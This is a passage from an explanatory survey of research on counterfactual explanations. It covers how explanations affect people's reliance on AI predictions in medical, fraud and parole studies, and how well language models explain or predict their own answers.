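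An explanation can change how often the person follows the model in each kind of disagreement. Let a be the share of disagreements in which the person follows the model when it is right, and b the share in which they follow it when it is wrong. Then

accuracy = 75% + 21.25% × a − 11.25% × b

Someone who follows the model in half of the disagreements, regardless of which side is right, scores 80%. An explanation that makes people follow the model more often, whether or not it is right, will raise that score, but never above 85%. To score higher than 85%, a person has to be right more than half of the time when they overrule the model. Because the model is wrong in only 34.6% of disagreements, they can only do this by recognizing when it is more likely to be wrong.

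Overreliance is following a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. An experiment has to measure both, because a person who rejected every output would never overrely.

The assumption of independent errors also matters. If the person made a mistake in every case where the model did, the two would disagree in only 10% of cases. The model would be right in all of those, so no explanation could lift the score above 85%. The person can improve on the model only by using knowledge that it lacks. For example, a doctor may know that hospitals usually send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and the asthma counterfactual shows where to apply that knowledge.

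### Therapists assessing stroke patients

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested counterfactuals on seven therapists, with an average of almost 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no such experience. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how fully the arm moved and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for instance by leaning. Then they saw a neural network's assessment and could revise their own.

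In one condition, the screen also showed a chart of the three features that most affected the network's output. In the other, it showed the same chart and written counterfactuals. One was that the score would fall from full to limited range of motion if the shoulder and elbow measurements fell to 0.65 and 0.19. Everyone judged eight cases in each condition, and the network was wrong about five of the eight.

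Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21% compared with the chart alone. That figure is actually the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136, which combines a benefit with a drawback.

| | Change in wrong outputs accepted | Change in right outputs accepted | Net gain in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | −11 (out of 35) | −6 (out of 21) | 5 (out of 56) |
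| Students | −28 (out of 50) | −4 (out of 30) | 24 (out of 80) |

The students became much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The therapists mostly became more sceptical, since their acceptance rate fell by 31 percentage points for wrong outputs and 29 points for right ones. Scepticism helped because the network was wrong about most of the cases. If people reacted in the same way to a more accurate model, counterfactuals would help the therapists only if the model was wrong at least 48% of the time, and the students only if it was wrong at least 19% of the time. With a model that is right 85% of the time, counterfactuals would lead the therapists to make about 20 fewer right decisions in every 100, and the students about 3 fewer.

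People might well react differently to a better model, and with so few participants these rates are very rough. The chosen cases made the network look far worse than it was. In the researchers' own tests, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation.

Even with counterfactuals, both groups did worse on the cases where the network was wrong than they would have without the AI. The therapists' F1 score on those cases dropped by 8.6 points out of 100 after they saw the network's output with the chart, and by 2.8 points when they had counterfactuals too. The students' score dropped by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively.

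The content of the counterfactuals may not have caused the difference. The second condition contained everything in the first plus extra text, and people took an average of 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. They may have thought about the case for longer, or found the text confusing, as one therapist suggested it could be. A third condition with irrelevant text of the same length would have helped separate these possibilities.

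Participants rated their trust in the system at 73.8 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45.2 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower score better calibrated, because the network was right in only 37.5% of the cases. However, participants were asked whether they could trust the system's assessments, so their ratings aren't estimates of how often it is right. Confusing text could also lower trust, whatever the system's accuracy.

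### Trust is not correct reliance

A far larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then with the model's prediction. Some people got no explanation, and the others got one of four kinds, including counterfactuals.

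Wang and Yin tested whether explanations improved "calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. They expected people to know more about reoffending than about forests, and 83% of participants in a pilot agreed. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that, on the reoffending task, showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction worked better than the other explanations, while counterfactuals didn't seem to improve calibrated trust. This result deserves more weight than one from 17 people, although probably few of the participants were judges or foresters.

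Counterfactuals can also explain how confident a model is. If a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, it could help people decide whether to follow the model when they disagree with it. In the invented task, suppose the model is right in 80% of its high-confidence disagreements with the person and 40% of its low-confidence ones. Following the model only in the high-confidence disagreements would raise the score from 85% to 87.4%.

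*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes explanations that show what would have changed a model's confidence score. The researchers tested understanding by asking people which of several cases would get the highest score, and measured trust with a rating scale. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), a longer account of the work, reports that the explanations improved both, but leaves their effect on people's decisions to future research. Higher trust helps only if people had been rejecting too many correct predictions, so it wouldn't help someone who already followed the model whenever they disagreed with it.

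Some researchers measure trust by what people do. In the house-price experiment that compared single-point counterfactuals with ranges, Röber and colleagues found that only ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than no explanation did. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the houses. Observing behavior is more informative than using a questionnaire, but it measures how much people relied on the AI, and more reliance improves decisions only where the AI is closer to the truth than the person.

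*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested three kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, for an AI that predicts how a business process will turn out. The experiment varied how accurate participants thought the AI was. Among those who thought it less accurate, counterfactuals raised average agreement with the AI from 3.16 to 3.48, the highest of the three kinds of explanation. Agreement was also highest with counterfactuals among those who thought the AI accurate. The paper suggests that users performed worse because they relied on the AI too much.

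Counterfactuals made people more sceptical in the stroke experiment but more compliant in this one. The effect probably depends on what the counterfactual shows. The age-83 counterfactual makes the pneumonia model look sensible and may persuade a doctor to follow it, while the asthma one may lead the doctor to overrule it. The program that picks the changed case can therefore sway the doctor either way, even though it has no information about whether the doctor or the model is right.

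Some evidence is more positive. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022), a large study of people working with software agents, reports benefits of counterfactual explanations and shortcomings of confidence scores. But other kinds of explanation also often fail to help people decide when to follow or overrule a model. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that people tended to be more accurate when they saw an AI's prediction, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further. People could partly tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations didn't significantly change this ability.

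### Fraud analysts under realistic conditions

An experiment can also find a benefit that would disappear in real work. In 2021, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations made three professional fraud analysts more accurate at reviewing online purchases. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts and retailer, but made the task more like the analysts' real job.

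The new study kept the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas half of the purchases in the earlier study were fraudulent. Analysts could now pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work, instead of having to accept or reject it. The researchers also measured lost revenue instead of accuracy. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, while blocking a legitimate one costs $80, so an analyst who makes fewer mistakes can still lose the retailer more money.

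The researchers tested three methods that list the most important features, along with two controls. One control showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed obviously irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each condition.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% |
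| Data and the model's risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP explanations | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanations | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% |
| With LIME explanations | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate but didn't clearly save money. Adding explanations did not significantly improve revenue or accuracy. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss in the table. Neither difference is significant, but the pattern shows how misleading accuracy could be here.

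TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The average times include a ten-minute penalty for every case passed to a senior colleague, and analysts passed on slightly more cases with TreeSHAP (3.2%, against 2.2% with the score alone). These extra referrals account for about 6 of the 16 seconds that TreeSHAP added to the average. Analysts were also more confident in their decisions with real explanations, although the decisions were no better.

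Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their study can't show which change removed the earlier benefit. It also had only three analysts, who saw the explanations in a fixed order. It didn't test counterfactuals, so it can't show that they would fail, but its design could be used to test them. There is little reason to expect the stroke result to hold at a realistic error rate until someone tests it.

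Lee and Chew's work with seven therapists still seems to be the closest thing to a test of counterfactuals with professionals. Recent experiments have mostly used participants who weren't professionals or explanations that weren't counterfactuals. For example, in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions and showed them how ethnically biased the AI might be. The explanations reduced bias compared with unaided decisions. Daish and colleagues also note that it is still hard to get teams of people and AI to outperform both the people and the AI. In the invented task, such a team would have to score above 85%.

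### How closely people read explanations

All of this assumes that people read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) also assumed this when they designed the University of Bremen experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. The 283 participants in their analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Most participants also got an explanation of which features mattered, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

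To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The hidden test exaggerates the problem because it was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read on. Across the whole experiment, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This is mildly good news for explaining unexpected predictions, since people spend more time on those.

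Looking longer didn't guarantee better judgement, though. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. At those rates, the person in the invented task would score 81.4%, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the model. In the experiment, participants' scores rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's 73%.

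Text explanations held people's attention longest and made them much more likely to switch. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them without helping them tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. DHInsights, a digital health publication, reports a similar problem among laypeople making diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also read an explanation from a language model.

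These explanations were not counterfactuals, but a counterfactual in words is also a short text that accompanies a prediction. Spillner and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their first choice if they had taken longer to make it. Asking a doctor to decide before seeing the model's advice may therefore prevent some over-reliance but cause some under-reliance.

### Explanations that make mistakes easy to see

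People catch an AI's mistakes if the explanation makes checking easy enough. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had people work with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. In a small follow-up with 31 people on a hard version, some saw an explanation that highlighted in blue where the AI's route went through a wall. They relied on wrong answers less than people whose explanation stopped after the route crossed the wall. Across the five main experiments, overreliance also depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money people could earn. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations in other studies may have failed partly because they didn't make the AI's answers easy enough to check.

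This may be the best account of when a counterfactual will help. Anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong, but a counterfactual is true of the model even when its prediction is wrong, so the reader has to compare it with something they already know. A doctor can do this quickly with asthma, but it is much harder with a shoulder measurement of 0.65, even for a therapist who has watched patients move their arms for years.

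*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes how people compare an explanation with their intuitions about the right answer, the features and the AI's limitations. Any of these intuitions may lead them to overrule the AI. In that study, lists of features increased overreliance, and examples led to better decisions than lists did.

A system could also choose its explanation according to how much the person trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when their trust was above 8 out of 10, reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in almost all the settings it tested. Supporting explanations helped when trust was low. A pneumonia system built this way might show the asthma counterfactual to a doctor who usually accepts its advice without question. But it would have to keep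 asking doctors how much they trust it, which could become tiresome on a busy ward.

### Evidence for and against the doctor's own view

Systems usually recommend an answer and then explain why it is correct, an approach sometimes called "recommend and defend". Tim Miller, who wrote the 2019 review of research on explanation, now thinks this approach is part of the problem. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes that decision support start from the person's hypotheses instead. The system would give evidence for and against each one and leave the decision to the person, without necessarily recommending anything.

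The pneumonia doctor might enter the hypothesis "this patient will die without a hospital bed". The system would then list what in the record supports it and what counts against it. One way to measure this is the weight of evidence, which compares how common a finding is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false:

weight = log₂ (probability of the finding if true / probability of the finding if false)

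The records in the invented example cover only what happened under the hospital's usual care, so the system would have to test the simpler hypothesis that the patient will die. Suppose 40% of the patients who died had low blood pressure, compared with 10% of those who survived. The ratio is 4, so low blood pressure has a weight of +2. If 5% of those who died had asthma, compared with 10% of the survivors, asthma has a weight of −1. If the two findings are independent within each group, the weights add up to +1, which doubles the odds of death.

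The new format still counts asthma as reassuring, because its weights come from the same records as the model and contain the same misleading correlation. But it lists asthma on a separate line, so a doctor who knows about the intensive care can cross it out and get +2 without first having to argue against a recommendation. A doctor who doesn't know about the intensive care would probably leave asthma in.

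Counterfactuals fit into this scheme. Miller counts contrastive explanations among the existing tools that can supply evidence, and a doctor who removes asthma from the model's input to see how the prediction changes is already testing their own hypothesis. He also accepts that recommendations may work best for some purposes, such as large-scale decisions.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea using weights of evidence. People given this evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people given a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with recommendations. The results are encouraging, but Miller was testing his own proposal, and doing better than other participants is easier than doing better than the model. In the invented task, a person without a recommendation is right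 75% of the time, so the evidence has to add more than 10 points to beat always following the model.

Developers have started to build such systems for medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that uses visual concepts to show evidence for and against different diagnoses of a skin image. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study, acknowledges that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It describes the effort as worthwhile when the stakes are fairly high and the decision-maker has time to explore the options.

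A hospital could limit the extra time by asking doctors for their own decision first and offering the evidence only when the model disagrees. In the invented task, that would happen in about a third of cases. If the evidence took as long to read as the counterfactuals in the stroke experiment, which added 18 seconds, it would add an average of about 6 seconds per patient. Doctors would still not be prompted to reconsider the 3.75% of patients whom both they and the model got wrong.

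## Changed prompts and unexpected answers from language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes a piece of text called a prompt and writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time. Someone who gets an unexpected reply can change the prompt and see whether the reply changes, just as the pneumonia doctor changed the patient's record. But a prompt has no fixed list of features to test. Any word could matter, and so could the order of the sentences or something the writer left out.

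It is also hard to change only one thing in a text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who tells a model that they sometimes get chest pain when they exercise. The model might suggest warming up properly. If the person adds a sentence about a new high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The added sentence introduces a possible cause, a recent change in habits and something the person could easily give up, and any of these could have changed the reply.

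The same prompt can get different replies. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero makes the software always pick the most probable word, which removes most of the variation. But the reply then doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or almost evenly split between two answers.

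### Twenty runs of each prompt

Suppose a doctor pastes a note about an elderly pneumonia patient into a chatbot and asks whether to admit her. The doctor expects "admit", but the chatbot recommends sending her home. The doctor suspects that the note's sentence about asthma led to this answer, so the doctor runs the original prompt and two edited versions 20 times each, starting a new conversation every time.

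| Sentence in the note | Runs that recommend sending her home |
|---|---|
| "She manages her asthma well at home with an inhaler." (original) | 18 of 20 |
| "She does not have asthma." | 3 of 20 |
| "At home, she controls her asthma well with an inhaler." | 17 of 20 |

Changing the sentence lowers the rate of the unexpected answer from 90% to 15%, a drop of 75 percentage points. With n runs of each prompt and rates p₁ and p₂, a simple 95% confidence interval for the drop is

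(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which here is 75 ± 20 points, or roughly 55 to 95. The formula is a little crude for only 20 runs, and a method better suited to small samples (Newcombe's) gives 46 to 87. The drop is large either way. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many runs.

The third version changes the wording but keeps the facts. Its rate is 5 points below the original's, which could easily be chance, so the doctor can reject the idea that every edit to this sentence would have changed the answer. One rewording with 20 runs can't show that wording has no effect, since the interval for the drop goes up to about 25 points. Trying several rewordings would be a better check.

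A doctor who ran each prompt only once could misjudge the effect of the wording. If the model's true rate of answering "send her home" is 90% for the original prompt and 85% for the harmless rewording, there is a 13.5% chance that the original gets "send her home" and the rewording gets "admit". The doctor would then think the wording had determined the answer.

The second version removed the asthma, the inhaler and the fact that the patient manages well at home, so the comparison can't show whether the chatbot treats asthma as protective, as the invented pneumonia model does. The doctor therefore tries two more sentences. With "She manages her arthritis well at home with tablets", the chatbot gives the unexpected answer in 16 of 20 runs. With "She has asthma and uses an inhaler", it does so in 5 of 20. So the chatbot seems to be responding to the statement that she manages well at home,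 and the asthma hardly matters.

The doctor suspected a particular sentence from the start. Someone with no particular sentence in mind might delete each of the note's 20 sentences in turn, but this can produce false alarms. Even if no sentence mattered and the true rate stayed at 90%, there would be a 59% chance that at least one deletion brought the count down to 15 or fewer out of 20 runs. Rerunning the versions with low counts, and counting only the new runs, guards against this.

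### Using one model to write changed cases for another

Writing edited prompts by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model write them. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) ask one model to change a single concept in a text, such as the atmosphere in a restaurant review, while keeping certain others fixed. They then give the edited text to the model they want to explain. They choose which concepts to keep fixed using a diagram, drawn up beforehand, of which concepts influence which.

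Because any one rewrite may change something by accident, Gat and colleagues average over K of them:

estimated effect = average of [f(changed text) − f(original text)] over the K changed texts

They tested this on 24 concept changes and five models, and averaging over several changed texts improved every method. Because generating text is slow and expensive, they also developed a method that finds an existing text that differs in the right respect, which can be up to 1,000 times faster.

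They also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals rank concepts in the right order of influence, while explanations that ignore causes can get the order wrong. The proof assumes that the diagram is right and that the changed texts are, on average, good approximations of the true counterfactuals. A changed text can easily be a poor approximation. For example, a writing model asked to remove the asthma from the asthma sentence might well have also removed the good news about coping at home.

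Sometimes the aim is to find any small edit that changes the answer, as in the searches over tables of features. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe a program for this called iFlip:

1. A language model edits the text to get a chosen answer.
2. The program gives the edited text to the model being explained and stops if the answer is the chosen one.
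3. Otherwise it returns the text to the language model with feedback, and repeats.

The feedback can be the explained model's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most to it, or written criticism from the language model itself. The table compares iFlip, using written criticism, with an older method that makes a single attempt. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the edits in both cases. The explained model was BERT, a much smaller and older language model used here to classify text. Similarity has a maximum of 1, for texts with the same meaning.

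| Text | Answer changed, one attempt | Answer changed, iFlip | Similarity, one attempt | Similarity, iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News articles | 41.6% | 90.0% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | 40.2% | 56.6% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Sentence pairs, second sentence edited | 53.4% | 68.0% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

For the sentence pairs, BERT had to judge whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. iFlip changed the answer more often on all four tasks, but usually with larger edits. The edited news articles in particular were very different from the originals, so it would be harder to tell which part of the edit changed the answer.

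Most of the improvement seems to come from checking and trying again. When a smaller model, OLMo2-7B, wrote the edits, the single-attempt method changed BERT's answer for 30.8% of news articles. iFlip changed it for 74.2% with no feedback, 73.5% with written criticism and 79.4% with a list of randomly chosen words. Stopping at the first success also mattered, because further rounds sometimes undid a successful edit. Three people rated iFlip's edits well above those of two other methods, but they judged only ten news articles and weren't tested on whether the edits helped them understand BERT.

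BERT always gives the same label to the same text, so one check per edit is enough. The doctor's chatbot would need more, because it gave a different answer to a harmless rewording in 3 of 20 runs, or 15%. A program that tried up to six such rewordings, running each once, would have a 62% chance of seeing the answer change and stopping there, even though none of its edits had any effect. Anyone who finds an edit this way should run it many more times before believing that it changed the answer.

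### The model's own explanation

Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer is much easier than editing its prompt. But the model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the answer. It is better to treat the explanation as a claim to test. If the doctor's chatbot said it recommended home care because people with asthma recover well from pneumonia, the arthritis version would count against that claim, because replacing the asthma with arthritis hardly changed the rate.

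Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this kind of test into a measure called counterfactual simulatability, adapting the test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for people. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. From this, a reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered the opposite. The explanation was factually correct but would lead a reader to mispredict GPT-4's next answer.

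To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers dropped the questions with no implied answer and asked the model the rest. An explanation's precision is the share of these remaining questions where the model's answer matched the implied one. They also measured generality, which is higher when the questions differ more.

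On yes-or-no questions that need several facts to answer, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's had 81% to 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Precision was similar whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering or explained its answer afterwards. It was also almost unrelated to how factual and logical people found an explanation (the correlation was about 0.01). Chen and colleagues therefore doubt that training models to write explanations people approve of would make the explanations more precise.

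To extend the method to longer answers, Limpijankit and colleagues split each explanation into small points and count how many hold for the model's reply to a related prompt. For GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Precision was also lower for medical suggestions in tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.

The method may explain part of the gap. GPT-4 Turbo split the medical explanations correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for the news explanations. A related medical question could also repeat all of the patient's old symptoms and add a new fact, like the caffeine supplement. The explanation would then lose points even though the model was right to change its advice.

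High precision can also be misleading. One explanation for a summary was that it should include the key event. Almost any summary of a news story does that, so a reader would have expected it without the explanation. Neither study compared its results with what people would have predicted from the answer alone.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to changed versions of the questions. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them. The researchers changed the questions in seven ways, and the volunteers made 100 predictions for each type of change in each round.

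| How the researchers changed the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption behind the question | 36% | 40% |
| Had GPT-3.5 write a new version | 56% | 54% |
| Had GPT-4 write a new version | 46% | 47% |
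| Had Llama 3.3 write a new version | 58% | 58% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The volunteers' overall accuracy rose by 2 points. A simple comparison of the two rates gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +7 points, so the gain could be chance. But the explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The volunteers' comments help explain this. An explanation was useful when it stated a rule that also applied to the changed question, but it could also distract the volunteers. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

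Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help both people and other language models predict GPT-4's answers. The evidence is much stronger for the language models. With explanations, the weaker of the two models making predictions gained about 30 points and the stronger gained about 15. But a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so its gains are weak evidence of how much people would learn.

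*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It measures how much a model's explanation helps a separate model predict the first model's answers to related cases. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. They also contained information about the model that an outside observer couldn't have worked out, which suggests that models have some access to what drives their own answers. But the predictor was also a model, and a person reading the same explanations may not be able to use the information in them.

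### Asking what would have changed the answer

The most direct question to ask a chatbot is what would have made it answer differently. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual, and anyone can check it by giving the model the changed prompt in a new conversation to see whether its answer changes.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models on six sets of questions. Each model answered a question, rewrote it to get a different answer chosen by the researchers, and then answered the rewritten version. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a parcel weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed one number, which made the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when given the new problem.

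The rewritten film reviews got the chosen answer between 42% and 99% of the time, depending on the model, but the rewritten maths problems did so only 0% to 13% of the time. These figures are an imperfect measure of how well the models predict their own behaviour. A model that can write praise can turn a negative review into a positive one without making any such prediction, and a model that fails to write a problem whose answer is 25 may just be bad at arithmetic.

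The result also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the prompt. Mistral Small never gave the target answer to a revised maths problem in a new conversation, but gave it 86% of the time when the request to revise the problem was still in the prompt. That request contained the target answer, so the model may have repeated it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a counterfactual and then checks it in the same chat could easily be misled this way.

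Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used a harder test, asking whether the suggested change was close to the smallest one that would have worked. To find the smallest change, they built three simple datasets with two to four features each and had the model make predictions for every possible combination. One dataset had 1,600 houses, and the model had to predict whether each would sell for more than $1.5 million.

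The seven models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, most suggestions worked but changed far more than necessary. When asked what would have put a cheaper house above $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. That answer is correct, but a user can learn almost nothing from it about the point at which o3's prediction changes.

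When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the models usually suggested changes that were too small to work. On the income dataset, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows o3's results. Overshoot is how much further than necessary the successful suggestions went, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.

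| Dataset | Overshoot, any change | Overshoot, smallest change | Found the smallest change when asked for any | Found it when asked for the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Stronger models released since then may do better, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its score on this test. A program that tries out changes and runs the model on each would have found the smallest one every time on datasets this small.

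### Tracing a surprising failure by editing the prompt

The failure is surprising, because we might expect a model to be able to identify roughly what would reverse its own prediction. Mayne and colleagues considered several explanations and looked for the cause mainly by changing the prompts, as the doctor did with the note.

| Possible cause | What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
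| The request was badly worded | 20 versions of each request, with Llama 3.3 70B on house prices | No version produced changes that were both sufficient and small |
| The model's predictions vary too much to have a clear dividing line | 50 versions of the income question, with Llama 3.3 70B at a high temperature | 91.4% of the changes that had failed still failed under all 50 versions |
| The model can't tell which change is smaller | Picking the nearest of four cases, with all seven models | o3 was right 100% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 72% |
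| The model doesn't try to predict its own answer | A six-step plan telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to do so, on house prices | The share of changes that worked rose only from 21.4% to 23.3% |

The first two tests work like the harmless rewording in the invented case. The failure persisted across the rewordings, so neither the phrasing of one request nor random variation can explain most of it. This conclusion applies only to Llama 3.3 70B on one dataset in each test, and the other six models might be more sensitive to wording.

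o3 picked the nearest case every time, so difficulty measuring distance can't explain its failures. Llama picked the wrong case more than a quarter of the time, so this difficulty could explain some of its failures.

The last explanation is the least settled. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. The model compared distances correctly, but it treated the dividing line as another model's and never checked whether a change would reverse its own prediction. The researchers suspected this was the cause, so they edited the prompt to make the model predict its own answers. It did, but often wrongly, and its results hardly improved. So not trying to predict itself was at most a small part of the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether the model is unable to predict itself or could do so with a better strategy.

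Mayne and colleagues suspect that the deeper reason is training, which rewards a model for predicting text and solving problems but never for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. To test this, researchers would have to train a model with such a reward, rather than edit its prompts, and see whether its counterfactuals improved.
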